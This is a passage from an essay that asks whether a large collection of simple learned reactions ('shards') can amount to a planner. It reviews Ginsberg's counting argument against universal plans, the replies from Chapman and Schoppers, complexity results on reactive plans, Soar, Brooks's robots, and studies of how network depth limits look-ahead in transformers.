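It is also doubtful that many collections of shards meet the conditions. Shard theorists describe a shard as working in contexts like those where it once brought reward. A person who reliably gets juice at home may fail to get it in a foreign railway station. If the failure rate is 1 for even some goals, the bound in Theorem 1 places no limit on the error, so the theorem doesn't cover a collection that is competent only in familiar contexts.

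*World Models in Pieces* (2026) assumes that general agents don't perform equally well at everything. For each transition, it defines a set of goals that isolates that transition, then examines whether a low failure rate on those goals at a modest depth is enough to recover an accurate prediction. This suits shards better than a guarantee over all goals. A mind that handled deep goals well in the kitchen and badly elsewhere would have a good model of the kitchen but gaps in its model of other places.

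The theorems are also hard to apply even in the kitchen, because their agents take any goal as an input, including the goal of getting juice no more than three times in ten pulls. A juice shard has no such input. It pushes towards juice, and an investigator can't make it aim for a moderate amount. The theorems would apply only to a mind whose shards can serve goals set from outside or goals it has just made up. People can pursue such goals, and this is one of the abilities that the juice story doesn't explain.

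Better competence tests can show that a mind contains the relevant information, and changing the reward or the route in new ways can make stored reactions a less likely explanation for its behavior. To establish that the mind uses its predictions to choose, an investigator has to alter a prediction inside it and see whether the choice changes. Researchers have begun to do this with small trained networks.

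## Why sheer size does not turn reactions into a planner

A mind with enough ready-made reactions might never need to plan. Block's conversation machine relies on this possibility, and some AI researchers considered it for robots in the 1980s. If a robot stops to plan, the world may change before it finishes. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed working out in advance what the robot should do in every situation and storing the answers, which he called a universal plan. His doctoral thesis, *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* (Schoppers, 1989), contrasts this with committing the robot to one expected course of events.

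A universal plan is a fixed function that gives an immediate action for every possible situation, where "stop and think" doesn't count as an immediate action. Small shards would together form a universal plan if each had only a trigger and a response, with no memory, and if together they covered every situation. If universal plans are practical, enough of these shards could do a planner's job through sheer number.

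Matthew Ginsberg, an AI researcher at Stanford, argued that a large set of reactions does not make a capable planner. *AI Magazine* published his argument in 1989 (Vol. 10, No. 4), along with replies by Schoppers and David Chapman and his response to them.

### Counting plans and circuits

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, set aside the work of computing the right reactions and asked only how much hardware it takes to store them. His imaginary robot has n sensors, each either on or off, and a possible actions, each of which it can perform or not. He assumed that every combination of sensor readings can occur and that the readings are enough to settle what the robot should do. The robot then faces 2^n situations, and in each of them it chooses one of 2^a combinations of actions. The number of different universal plans is therefore

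(2^a)^(2^n).

Suppose a baby has two sensors, one that detects juice in front of it and one that detects a free hand, and its only action is grabbing. It can be in four situations and either grabs or doesn't in each, so there are 16 possible plans. With three sensors there are 256, and with ten there are 2^1024, a number with 309 digits.

Ginsberg then counted the circuits that could carry out these plans. A circuit consists of gates, components that each turn two on-or-off inputs into one output. There are 16 types of gate, because a gate has four possible pairs of inputs and can answer each pair in two ways. In a circuit of g gates, every gate needs two incoming connections and every action needs one, which makes 2g + a connections. Each can come from any of the g gates or n sensors. So there are at most

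16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits of g gates. Each one carries out a single plan, so if there are fewer circuits than plans, most of the plans need a bigger circuit.

To find the size a typical plan needs, set the two numbers equal. For one action, taking logarithms to base 2 gives

2^n = 4g + (2g + 1) log₂(g + n).

With ten sensors, the answer is about 62 gates. It rises to about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, 20.4 million for 30 and 15 billion for 40. Slightly smaller circuits fall far short. With ten sensors, 50-gate circuits can carry out fewer than one plan in 2^227.

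Each extra sensor nearly doubles the number of gates a typical plan needs. Ginsberg pointed out that an approximate plan would not usually be much smaller. A robot might tolerate moving 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, but it still has to decide whether to move, and for a typical plan that decision alone takes a number of gates that grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

### A table the size of the neocortex

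The same equation gives a rough comparison with the brain if we assume that the neocortex has 100 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and count each synapse as one gate. The 100 trillion is a round figure, not a measurement. A typical reaction table with 53 yes-or-no inputs needs about 93 trillion gates, and one with 54 needs about 180 trillion, so a neocortex used entirely as an arbitrary reaction table could handle 53 inputs.

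The exact number of synapses hardly affects the limit. Ten times as many would raise it to 56 inputs, and a tenth as many would lower it to 49. Unlike gates, synapses vary in strength, and a nerve cell combines the effects of many of them. But even if each synapse did the work of a thousand gates, the table would cover only 63 inputs, which is one too few to record which of a chessboard's 64 squares are occupied, let alone by which pieces.

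Learning imposes a tighter limit than storage. Reward can only strengthen responses that the learner has made, in situations it has met. Someone who learned the right response to a new situation every second for eighty years, or about 2.5 billion seconds, could cover every combination of 31 binary inputs. With more inputs, the person would have to generalise from familiar situations to new ones. An arbitrary table makes this impossible, because the right action in one row provides no information about the right action in any other.

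### Planners are circuits too

Ginsberg noticed that his argument against universal plans might also apply to planners. A computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates, so if most universal plans need more gates than anyone could build, no planner on a real computer can reproduce those plans either. He exempted planners because people evidently solve many problems by "figuring out what to do", and he hoped that programs could copy their methods. He admitted that this depends on the world being fairly predictable.

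That admission weakens his case, because if predictability lets a small planner do well, it might let a small set of reactions do well too. Ginsberg therefore needed tasks that a small planner could handle but a small set of reactions could not, and he offered three examples.

One task was to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9!, or 362,880, possible arrangements. Nils Nilsson had found a universal plan for this task, but it relied on sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first to uncover another. Ginsberg objected that the sensors solved the difficult part of the problem.

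Another example was chess. A player who attacks the queen and expects a particular reply can put off planning for other replies until one of them happens. A universal plan must include an answer to every reply in advance, and moving one piece by a single square can change the right answer completely.

In the last case, a baby keeps moving the first block while you fetch the second. You could carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. The right choice depends on the blocks, where the baby is, and whose baby it is.

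These examples make it plausible that good decisions depend on many facts in combination, but they don't rule out the possibility that a short set of rules could produce such decisions. Ginsberg thought approximate universal plans were reasonable for walking or playing a video game, and he didn't object to storing responses to all the likely contingencies. He objected to relying on reactions for tasks where an agent can do better by thinking harder, which is how he suggested defining cognitive behaviour.

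### Chapman's Blockhead

Chapman had worked with Phil Agre on Pengi, a program that played a video game without making plans. Ginsberg classed Pengi as an approximate universal plan. In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), Chapman replied that the counting argument applies to any computation with many inputs. Vision is possible even though there are far too many functions from images to descriptions for most of them to have circuits of a reasonable size. Most combinations of pixels never occur in real scenes, and a visual system can sort those that do into categories with fairly little computation. Chapman expected the relation between seeing and acting to have similar structure.

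Chapman also argued that a little memory changes the problem. A universal plan responds only to the current sensor readings, whereas Pengi's visual system keeps some information from one moment to the next, so Pengi can respond differently to identical readings. He cited work by John Tsotsos on vision, in which a small amount of memory reduces the circuitry needed from exponential in the number of pixels to proportional to it.

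To make his case, Chapman spent a day writing a program called Blockhead. He gave it a more general version of the fruitcake task, copying whichever stack is furthest to the right. His demonstration used 45 blocks, which have 45! (about 10^56) possible arrangements. By Ginsberg's count, an arbitrary table for that many situations would need about 3 × 10^53 gates to make a single yes-or-no decision. Blockhead's controller has 152 gates, and Chapman reports that it acts correctly in every arrangement.

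The controller gets information about the scene only through a visual system with five markers, which are movable pointers to places in the image. The visual system reports whether each marker is on a block, on the table or in empty space, which letter a marked block carries, and whether two markers are in the same place. The controller can move a marker by a set distance, to another marker, to the next object in some direction, or to a block with a certain letter. Its only physical action is to put one marked thing on another.

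Blockhead copies a stack as follows:

1. It drops a "model" marker on any block, moves it down to the table and then up by one block. It then makes the marker jump to the right until there is nothing further along. The marker is now on the bottom block of the stack to copy.
2. It reads that block's letter and drops a "target" marker on a block with the same letter.
3. It sends a "top" marker to the target and moves it up until it reaches empty space, then down by one block. This marks the top of the pile that contains the target.
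4. If the top and target markers are in different places, something is covering the target. Blockhead puts the top block on the table, at a spot that a fourth marker keeps track of, and repeats step 3.
5. Once the target is clear, Blockhead places it on the new stack, whose top has the fifth marker.
6. It moves the model marker up by one block. If the marker is in empty space, the copy is complete. Otherwise Blockhead returns to step 2.

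The controller consists of triggers and responses, such as "if the top marker is in empty space, move it down". Subshards could have the same form, although Chapman designed this circuit rather than training it with reward. The controller can be small because it ignores most of the scene. When another block covers the one to be moved, the controller puts the covering block on the table, whichever block it is. Millions of arrangements that differ only in the blocks on top therefore get the same response.

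The comparison between 152 gates and 10^53 makes Blockhead look somewhat smaller than it is, since the 152 gates don't include the visual system. Chapman's visual system also read the blocks' positions and letters directly from the simulation instead of working them out from an image. But Ginsberg's objection to Nilsson's sensors is weaker here, because moving, jumping and finding would be useful in many other tasks. Reading letters is the exception, but Chapman pointed out that coloured blocks would pose the same problem and that human vision handles colours easily.

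Blockhead stacks blocks much better than Ginsberg's argument would suggest, but it isn't a planner, because it doesn't predict where a move will lead or compare it with other moves. Suppose two blocks carry the right letter, one in the open and the other under ten more. Blockhead uses whichever one its visual system happens to find, so it may dig out the buried block unnecessarily. It still succeeds because the table always has room and no move makes the task impossible. Finding the shortest solution is much harder. Bylander (1994) cites two proofs that this problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

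Chapman acknowledged that Pengi worked in only one domain, did not improve with practice, and could not detect some kinds of novelty. He hoped that learning would fix all three limitations. He also accepted that many tasks require plans, and described Pengi's architecture as good at getting around in the world but not at solving problems.

### Reactions as stored answers

Schoppers (1989) defended universal plans differently in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*. He treated reactions as a cache, a store of ready answers that takes space but saves time when the agent has to act. He thought it undesirable to rely entirely on either stored answers or fresh computation, but he wanted to use more storage than Ginsberg did. Each stored reaction would cover a whole class of situations.

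Five years later, Schoppers (1994) challenged the counting argument in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*. The argument treats the sensors as independent, but facts about blocks constrain one another. If the red block is directly on the blue one, it can't also be directly on the green one. Schoppers therefore counts only the states that can occur, and estimates that with w such states, an average plan grows roughly as w/log w. That is still enormous, because N blocks have about N^N arrangements. Yet universal plans for stacking blocks grow only about as fast as N³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 makes such a plan about eight times larger, while the number of arrangements rises from about ten billion to about 10^26.

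Schoppers attributed the difference to variables. A rule such as "if x is on the block you need, move x" works for any block x, so the robot doesn't need a separate rule for each block. Blockhead's markers serve the same purpose. Both approaches need fewer rules because of what their triggers can refer to, and adding more rules of the old kind would not achieve this.

In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished pure reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, from caching reactive plans, which cover only some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning. He thought his opponents accepted the distinction, although Chapman would dislike the word "plan". The counting argument is a problem only for pure reactive plans. With caches, Ginsberg worried about what happens when they contain no answer. Schoppers had shown that a decision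 tree could cut the time to find a stored reaction by some 30 per cent, but Ginsberg thought that the lookup probably took little computation anyway and that most of the computation would be needed in situations nobody had prepared for.

The experienced courier and the overtrained rats both behave as though they are using a cache. In the caching plans that Ginsberg describes, the stored answers come mainly from earlier planning. Even if shards are caches, reward can fill them by trial and error, so a collection of shards can contain excellent reactions that no planner worked out.

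### A task that defeats small, fast plans

In the 1989 exchange, Ginsberg counted arbitrary functions, and his opponents pointed out that real tasks have structure. In 1996 Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström of Linköping University showed that structure isn't always enough. Their paper *On the Size of Reactive Plans* describes simple, orderly planning tasks that almost certainly have no small, fast universal plan.

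In this setting, a situation is a list of facts that are each true or false. Every action has preconditions and changes certain facts. A universal plan may propose only actions that are currently possible, and it must report success exactly when the agent has reached the goal. It is complete if following it leads to the goal from every situation from which the goal is reachable. "Small" and "fast" mean that the plan's size and the time for each decision grow no faster than some polynomial, such as n³, as the task gets bigger.

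Their proof uses a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle has n switches and a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". To solve it, one must find a setting of the switches that meets every condition. Jonsson and Bäckström turn this into a planning task:

- All the switches start unset. The agent can set each one to on or off, but cannot change it afterwards.
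- The agent can tick off a condition when at least one of its alternatives is true.
- The goal is to tick off every condition that anyone could write with n switches, of which there are at most 8n³. Conditions that are not part of the puzzle start out ticked.

Because of this last rule, all puzzles with n switches have the same actions and goal, and differ only in where they start. A single universal plan has to handle them all.

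Every action in this task is simple, but an early mistake can make the goal unreachable without any immediate sign. Suppose a puzzle has four conditions, and turning switch 1 off satisfies all of them. If switch 1 is on, each condition rules out a different one of the four ways to set switches 2 and 3. Turning switch 1 on therefore makes the puzzle unsolvable, even though the agent could still satisfy any single condition.

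If a small, fast and complete universal plan existed for every n, anyone could solve a 3SAT puzzle by starting from the situation for that puzzle and following the plan. This would take at most 8n³ + 2n actions, because each action makes one new fact true and none makes a fact false again. The plan would succeed if the puzzle had a solution and give up if it had none. So a modest-sized device for each n would be enough to solve 3SAT quickly.

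Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already proved that this would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. The hierarchy sorts classes of problems into levels. Near the bottom is NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Higher levels allow more alternations between "there is" and "for every", as in "is there a move that works against every reply?" If the hierarchy collapsed, the levels above the second would contain no problems that the second doesn't. Most complexity theorists believe that it doesn't collapse, though nobody has proved it. Jonsson and Bäckström's Theorem 16 therefore shows only that, unless the hierarchy collapses, universal plans for these tasks cannot be small, fast and complete all at once.

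Bart Selman proved a related result in 1994, under a similar assumption, for universal plans that find the shortest solutions in the blocks world. Blockhead avoids that difficulty because it accepts any solution, but doing so doesn't help in Jonsson and Bäckström's tasks.

The assumption behind Theorem 16 still stands, even though an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. That hypothesis held that puzzles of this kind take exponential time in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Aaronson (2026) reports that the new algorithm solves 3SAT in a time that grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slower than an exponential but still faster than any polynomial. The algorithm doesn't help with real puzzles either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with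 fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

### Trading size for time

Jonsson and Bäckström also proved, in Theorem 10, that a complete universal plan always exists if it is allowed to be either very large or very slow.

The large version is a complete table, arranged as a tree of yes-or-no questions about the facts. With 53 facts, the agent can find its action by answering 53 questions, but the tree has about nine quadrillion endings.

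The slow version is a short program that replans before every action. It finds the first step of a shortest route to the goal and takes it. The program is the same length for every task and needs only moderate memory, but a single decision can take exponentially long.

This program has to find shortest routes, or it may never reach its goal. Jonsson and Bäckström give an example with two facts, p and q, which we can picture as lamps. The goal is to turn p on. When q is on, the planner's plan is to turn q off and then turn p on. When q is off, its plan is to turn q on and then turn p on. Either plan would work if completed, but the agent replans after the first step, so it switches q on and off forever. The baby who keeps turning between the juice and a friendly adult has much the same problem. An agent that remembered and followed its plan would avoid the loop.

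Theorem 16 applies to any mechanism, so a planner that has to be small and answer quickly will also fail on some of these puzzles. The theorem therefore doesn't show that planning makes hard problems easy. A planner's advantage over a table is that it can use extra time.

The theorem also has limited bearing on any particular brain. It concerns worst cases and how size and time grow as tasks get bigger, so it doesn't establish a number of switches at which a brain must fail. People can't solve large 3SAT puzzles in their heads either. The proof depends on the switches staying as the agent sets them. If the agent could reset them, a short rule could go through all the settings in a fixed order, changing one switch at a time, until it found one that worked. The agent would be using trial and error in the world instead of in its head. This suits tasks where mistakes do little harm and there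 is plenty of time, but not choosing a bridge for a lorry, where a wrong choice could make the bridge collapse.

Random choice can help in some cases. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström prove that small, fast universal plans that act partly at random can be complete, in a suitably adjusted sense, for a restricted class of tasks, even though planning within that class is as hard as planning in general. They also compared their randomised planner, Stocplan, with the non-random planner Graphplan, and neither was consistently faster. Adding memory to small, fast plans looks less promising as a general remedy. Jonsson and Bäckström describe Selman's results on universal plans with internal state as "not encouraging".

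### What more shards would add

A larger collection of shards can store more reactions, which may be all an agent needs in familiar surroundings. A person with good reactions to ten thousand kitchen situations would seldom have to think while cooking. But storing more separate reactions soon stops helping when circumstances combine in new ways. If every combination of yes-or-no inputs needed its own arbitrary reaction, each added input would double the number of reactions to store, so doubling the neocortex would make room for about one more input.

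Ginsberg's argument doesn't refute shard theory, because real shards aren't arbitrary. Reward trains them in a world with many regularities, and they can share circuits that detect useful features. But the argument does undermine Udell's step from "large" to "smart". If a large collection of shards handles new situations well, its size can't be the whole explanation, since an equally large collection of unrelated reactions would handle them badly.

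A capable planner also needs general rules. Suppose the baby with the juice pouch learns to pull a blanket towards itself to get the pouch lying on it. It could learn one rule for juice on a blanket, another for a teddy bear on a blanket, and so on, and still have no rule for a set of keys. Or it could learn a single rule for getting anything it wants that is lying on something within reach. This rule has a variable, like the rules in Schoppers's plans, so it covers the keys straight away. A thousand narrow rules would take up more of the cortex and cover fewer cases.

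Even the general rule is only a better reaction. Like Blockhead, the baby could apply it without considering whether pulling the blanket will also tip over a cup of hot tea. Size could still help indirectly, by making room for a richer world model and for circuits that predict the spill. But a planner need not be large, since Jonsson and Bäckström's slow planner is a short program. Whether a collection of shards contains a planner depends on how its parts connect, especially on whether some circuits can hold a possible action in memory while others predict its consequences.

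## What simple rules need in order to plan together

The right connections can turn one simple rule into a planner. Suppose an agent has a map of twelve squares in its head, with a small circuit for each square. In the diagram, A is the agent, G is the goal and # is a wall. The agent can move up, down, left or right.

```
.  .  #  .
.  A  #  G
.  .  .  .
```

The goal is two squares to the right with a wall in between, so an agent that always stepped towards the goal would push against the wall forever. Instead, the circuit for each free square follows one rule: if this square is blank and the lowest number among its neighbours is k, write k + 1. At the start, the goal has the number 0 and every other free square is blank. All the circuits apply the rule at the same time, round after round.

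In round 1, the squares above and below the goal write 1. In round 2, the gap in the wall writes 2, and in round 3 the square to its left writes 3. After six rounds the map is full:

```
6  5  #  1
5  4  #  0
4  3  2  1
```

The agent then keeps stepping to the neighbouring square with the lowest number, which takes it down, right, right and up to the goal.

The agent takes a shortest route to the goal. Numbers spread by one square per round, so a square d steps from the goal can't get its number before round d. It gets one in that round because a neighbor d − 1 steps from the goal got its number in the round before. Every number is therefore the exact distance to the goal, and each step to a lower number brings the agent one step closer. This method is called breadth-first search, run here backwards from the goal.

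This is planning under the earlier definition, because the agent compares its possible steps by how far each would leave it from the goal, even though no circuit contains a whole route.

### When the wall moves

Suppose the top piece of the wall moves to the bottom, so that the gap is now at the top. If the old numbers stay on the map, the agent steps down to the 3, finds a wall where the 2 used to be, steps back to a 4, and repeats this forever. Once the map is wiped clean, the same rule produces new numbers, and the agent goes up instead of down:

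```
4  3  2  1
5  4  #  0
6  5  #  1
```

A second simple rule can do the wiping. It blanks any square, except the goal, that carries k and has no neighbour carrying k − 1. On this map, the two rules replace the old numbers with the right ones in seven rounds. If the wall cut the goal off completely, though, the numbers on the agent's side would rise forever, so the agent would need another way to find out that there was no route.

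The rule works for all 12 × 2^11, or 24,576, ways to place the goal and the walls on this map. Reward could instead have trained each circuit to store a fixed number, and the agent could follow those numbers just as well, but only until the goal or a wall moved, because each set of numbers is made for one arrangement.

### Taking the ingredients away

The rule needs numbers that persist, repeated rounds, and circuits that can read their neighbours. If any one of these is removed, the agent can't plan a route around the wall.

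If the numbers vanished before the neighbours could read them, every round would start from a map with no numbers. The squares next to the goal would write 1 every round, and the rest would stay blank. But the numbers only have to last one round. They would then cross the map in waves, and the agent could wait for a number to appear beside it, step there, and repeat. On the original map, it would still reach the goal in four steps.

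If the process stopped after two rounds, only the goal, the two squares next to it and the gap would have numbers. Every square next to the agent would be blank or wall. A third round puts a 3 below the agent, which is enough for it to make the right move. In general, a goal d steps away affects the agent's choice only after d − 1 rounds. Each round can run on the same circuits or on separate ones. Three copies of the map, each passing its numbers to the next, could carry out three rounds but not four.

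If the circuits couldn't read their neighbours, no number of rounds would help. The goal square would hold its 0, and no other square would write anything.

The agent also needs a way to choose between equally good moves. On the first map, the square to the agent's left carries a 5 and has two neighbours that carry 4, so an agent standing there could go either right or down.

### Rules that share a memory

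The map works because each circuit stands for a place, but most tasks don't come with a map. Production systems apply the same principle more generally. They are programs made of if-then rules that all read and change a shared working memory. One of the oldest still in use is Soar, which dates from the early 1980s and was meant as a basis for general intelligence. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986), in *Soar*, use the eight puzzle to explain how it works. In this puzzle, eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three board with one empty space.

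Soar works in cycles. In each cycle, all the rules that match the contents of working memory fire in parallel, and this repeats until no rule adds anything new. Some rules propose moves. Others add preferences, such as that a move is acceptable, better than another, or the worst available. A fixed decision procedure with no task-specific knowledge then uses these preferences to pick a move. If they don't determine a choice, Soar creates a subgoal of making that choice, and the rules start working on it.

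Suppose the board looks like this, and the tiles in the bottom row should end up as 7, 6, 5:

```
2  8  3
1  6  4
7  _  5
```

If Soar has no rules that favour one move over another in advance, it proceeds as follows:

1. A rule proposes three moves: 6 down, 7 right and 5 left.
2. No preference separates them, so the decision procedure can't choose. Soar creates a subgoal to break the tie.
3. Rules propose evaluating each move. No rule can evaluate "6 down" directly, so Soar creates a further subgoal, where rules copy the board and make the move on the copy.
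4. A rule compares the copy with the target. A move scores 1 if it puts a tile in its proper place and −1 if it takes a tile out of its proper place. So 6 down scores 1, and the other two moves score −1 each.
5. Rules turn these scores into preferences for 6 down over each of the others.
6. The tie is now broken, and the decision procedure selects 6 down.

Soar has looked one move ahead and used the predicted results to choose. The rules share information only through working memory, which serves the same purpose as the numbers on the map. The preferences let the consequences of an imagined move affect the real choice.

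In this example, Soar's behaviour amounts to hill climbing, a search method that always takes the move that improves the position most. Hill climbing is one of the "weak methods", so called because they need little knowledge of the task. *A Universal Weak Method* (Laird and Newell, 1983) had proposed organising knowledge so that a suitable kind of search emerges from whatever task knowledge the system has. In Soar, if the rules can detect only the finished puzzle, the result is depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as it can before trying another. If the rules include the fact that an opponent makes every other move, the result is minimax, the standard method for games such as chess. The programmer adds separate facts and preferences instead of writing a search procedure for each case.

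Soar has no separate search module, but its rules rely on a fixed program that contains the decision procedure and creates subgoals. Soar also comes with 52 general-purpose rules, including the ones that try out a move on a copy. In 1986, Laird and colleagues still listed "deliberate planning" among Soar's major missing features. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, says that planning in the current version results from the same process of getting stuck and creating subgoals. Soar therefore shows that many small rules can plan together in a suitable setting, but people designed that setting, so Soar is not evidence that reward would produce one.

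Soar's rules are quite like shards. Laird stresses that a rule is a piece of knowledge that applies in a certain context and contributes to a decision, rather than an action competing with other actions. This is close to Pope and Turner's idea that shards bid for plans. The current version of Soar can also learn from reward by adjusting numerical preferences that represent how much reward a move is likely to bring.

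Experiments with Soar also support the earlier conclusion that the number of rules matters less than what they do. One version configured computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation. With 232 rules and no advice about which options to try first, it took 1,731 decision cycles to complete a small job. Adding two rules that guided the search cut this to 243 cycles, and adding eight more cut it to 150.

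Soar can also turn its plans into reactions. When it completes a subgoal, it stores the result as a new rule, so that the same difficulty doesn't arise again. After evaluating "6 down", for example, it stores a rule that gives a score of 1 to any move that puts any tile in its place. In one eight puzzle, Soar examined 20 positions without learning, 15 when it learned along the way, and 10 when it tried the same puzzle again. Someone who looked only at the stored rules would see triggers and responses, even though a planner had produced them. So finding many such rules in a mind wouldn't show that the mind can't plan.

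### Robots with no central model

In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots on nearly the opposite principle. Each robot had layers of simple behaviours, such as wandering and avoiding obstacles. Every behaviour had its own connections to the sensors, and fixed wiring determined which behaviours overrode the others. The robots kept checking their sensors instead of consulting a model of the world.

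Kirsh's *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991) describes an imaginary insect of this kind that eats sugar and lives among slow predators. It feeds when it senses sugar, runs when a predator comes too close, and stops when something looms in front of it. It never predicts what its actions will lead to, even though it seems to choose between goals. In terms of the map, it has a way to settle conflicts but no way to use information about future outcomes when it acts.

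Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, thought that this approach could handle a surprising range of tasks. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, for instance, has to look carefully but doesn't have to look ahead, because a piece that fits now will still be right later. The approach fails when an action that looks good now leads to a dead end, a trap or a loop. Someone making tea for guests has to provide enough cups and water before pouring, and load the tray allowing for the plates still to come and the walk to the parlour.

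Kirsh raised two further problems. The first is that a creature with many desires can't just act on the strongest one. Kirsh calls that approach the refrigerator model of desire, in which someone opens the door and picks something to satisfy their hunger or thirst. The model doesn't explain why someone would turn down a poor breakfast in return for a voucher for a five-course lunch. The second problem is recovering from failure. When the usual repairs don't fix a radio, the repairer has to work out the cause, because the same symptom can need different repairs.

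A creature can get round some of these limits by storing information in its surroundings. Kirsh points out that people exploring unfamiliar ground leave markers to show where they have been. These markers partly replace the numbers on the map. Where markers are impractical, the explorer has to recognise places on the way back that it has seen only from the opposite direction. Kirsh thinks this requires a memory that doesn't depend on the explorer's point of view.

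Kirsh concludes that capable agents need concepts, meaning representations that combine freely, so that an agent that can think of an apple as red can also think of paint as red. His argument about dead ends does not support a conclusion this broad, because the agent on the map gets round a wall using circuits that each hold one number and have no concepts. Kirsh also doubted that linked simple machines could cope with a future that branches in complicated ways. The circuits on the map are such machines, and they cope with branching routes because their connections match the layout of the squares. The case for concepts is stronger for his other examples, such as taking advice or adapting a strategy to a new situation.

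Brooks replied to his critics that they had misread him. He rejected the representation schemes of traditional AI and any explicit representation of goals, but he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world" (quoted in *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its title with his best-known paper). Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that Brooks's robots contain as much representation as traditional systems do, and that what sets Brooks apart is his rejection of central control.

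If Müller is right, the map supports Brooks on the main point, since no circuit on it controls the others. But it counts against him on goals, because the numbers spread from a marker at the goal, and moving that marker redirects the whole map. A robot with a partial model but no such marker would need separate wiring for each destination.

### How depth limits look-ahead

Many trained networks pass their input once through a fixed series of layers. Each layer can do something like one round of work, so the number of layers limits how far ahead the network can look.

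*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) works out how large a network has to be to choose good actions in various planning tasks. The analysis covers networks that represent objects and the relations between them, including transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It works backwards from the goal. Suppose block A is on top of block B, and the goal is to clear B. The agent must clear A, free its hand, and then lift A off B. While freeing its hand, it must not put anything back on A, so it has one earlier result to protect.

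A task's regression width, k, is the largest number of results that the agent has to protect at once. For clearing a block, k = 1. The definition also requires that the agent can handle the subgoals in a suitable order without spoiling the best plan. With N facts that can each be true or false, a backward search takes time that grows no faster than about N^(k+1).

A network can carry out the same search if it has enough breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of objects the network can process together. A breadth of (k + 1) × β is enough, where β is the largest number of objects in a single fact. "A is on B" involves two objects, so a breadth of 4 is enough for clearing a block. Depth is the number of layers, and the depth needed grows in proportion to the length of the plan. It can be much smaller if a simple test of the situation shows which subgoal to pursue next, because the network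 then doesn't have to search through the alternatives.

Gripper, a standard test in which a robot carries balls between rooms, is an easy case. Mao and colleagues show that constant breadth and depth are enough for a goal that involves a single ball, however many balls there are. In Sokoban, a harder case, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse but can't pull them, so one careless push can leave a box permanently stuck in a corner. Mao and colleagues' method gives no constant breadth for Sokoban, and the depth grows with the size of the puzzle. These results are upper bounds, so they show that a network of a certain size is enough, but not that a smaller one must fail. Mao and colleagues say only that fixed-size networks probably can't solve Sokoban in general.

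One circuit per square is enough for the twelve-square map, where only the agent moves. But a warehouse with 50 free squares and 4 boxes has more than ten million arrangements of the boxes and the player, and the same method would need a circuit for each. Soar avoids this by creating only the positions it is currently considering, but it then needs more steps to work through them.

Mao and colleagues also trained networks to see whether too few layers would hurt in practice. In one task, a network had to pick three objects in sequence so that each matched the next, which required checking two matches ahead before making the first choice. Networks with one layer succeeded 20 per cent of the time with 10 objects and never with 50. Networks with two layers always succeeded, although they had trained only on sets of 10.

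In another task, the network had to find routes for trucks between cities. A three-layer network always succeeded with 10 cities, but only 30 per cent of the time with 30 cities and 23 per cent with 50. A network whose number of layers increased with the number of cities succeeded every time. When the task was to clear a block, three-layer networks always succeeded eventually because, like Chapman's Blockhead, they could keep moving blocks to the table. But with 50 blocks they took about 16 moves on average, while deeper networks took 3.5.

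### Doubling the horizon

The numbers on the map advance by one square per round because each circuit can read only its neighbours. In a transformer, any position can read from any other, so information can travel much faster. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a transformer's look-ahead can grow exponentially with its number of layers.

A transformer with only two layers can look for a route between two points by depth-first search. It receives a list of one-way connections between points, along with a start and a target, and writes down each point as it visits it. One component of the second layer gives a high score to any unvisited point that the search could visit next. Another gives a lower score to the point that the search came from. The transformer picks the point with the highest score, so the search moves forward while it can and backs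 out of dead ends. Neither component searches by itself, and both use the written list as a shared memory of where the search has been.

Further layers add look-ahead. Suppose each point already has a list of everything within four steps of it. If it reads the lists of all those points, it finds out what is within eight steps. Each extra layer can therefore double the range. For a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, Ma and Sojoudi prove that a horizon of

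L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

steps is possible. Three layers give a horizon of 2, six give 9, and ten give 129. On the map, a goal 129 steps away would take 128 rounds to affect the agent's choice.

This look-ahead is cruder than the map's because it shows only whether the target is within range of a possible next point, not how far away it is. The transformer takes the first point that passes the test, even if another is closer to the target. If no point passes, it goes back to ordinary depth-first search.

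The formula also describes what a transformer can do when its designers choose the connection strengths, and Ma and Sojoudi don't prove that training would find those strengths. Their learning result covers only the two-layer version, which has no look-ahead. They kept the first layer fixed and trained only part of the second, from a specially chosen starting point. The training examples were correct searches of a single small network of points, with the labels shuffled in every possible way. Under these conditions, the transformer provably learns to search any network with the same number of points. In an experiment with 16 points, it eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test positions.

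This is good evidence that training can make two simple components search together. But the transformer learned by imitating correct searches, not from reward.

### Which conditions are necessary

The map, Soar and the transformer all contain some kind of world model: the layout of the squares, the rules for sliding tiles, or the list of connections. They also meet four other conditions:

1. Information about consequences reaches the present choice. This is necessary by the earlier definition of planning. The information can spread backwards from the goal, as on the map, or come back from an imagined move, as in Soar.

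2. The parts share state, so that one circuit's result lasts until another has used it. This is necessary for looking more than one step ahead. A single memory that every circuit can read is helpful, but the map works without one. The state can even be outside the agent, like Kirsh's trail markers.

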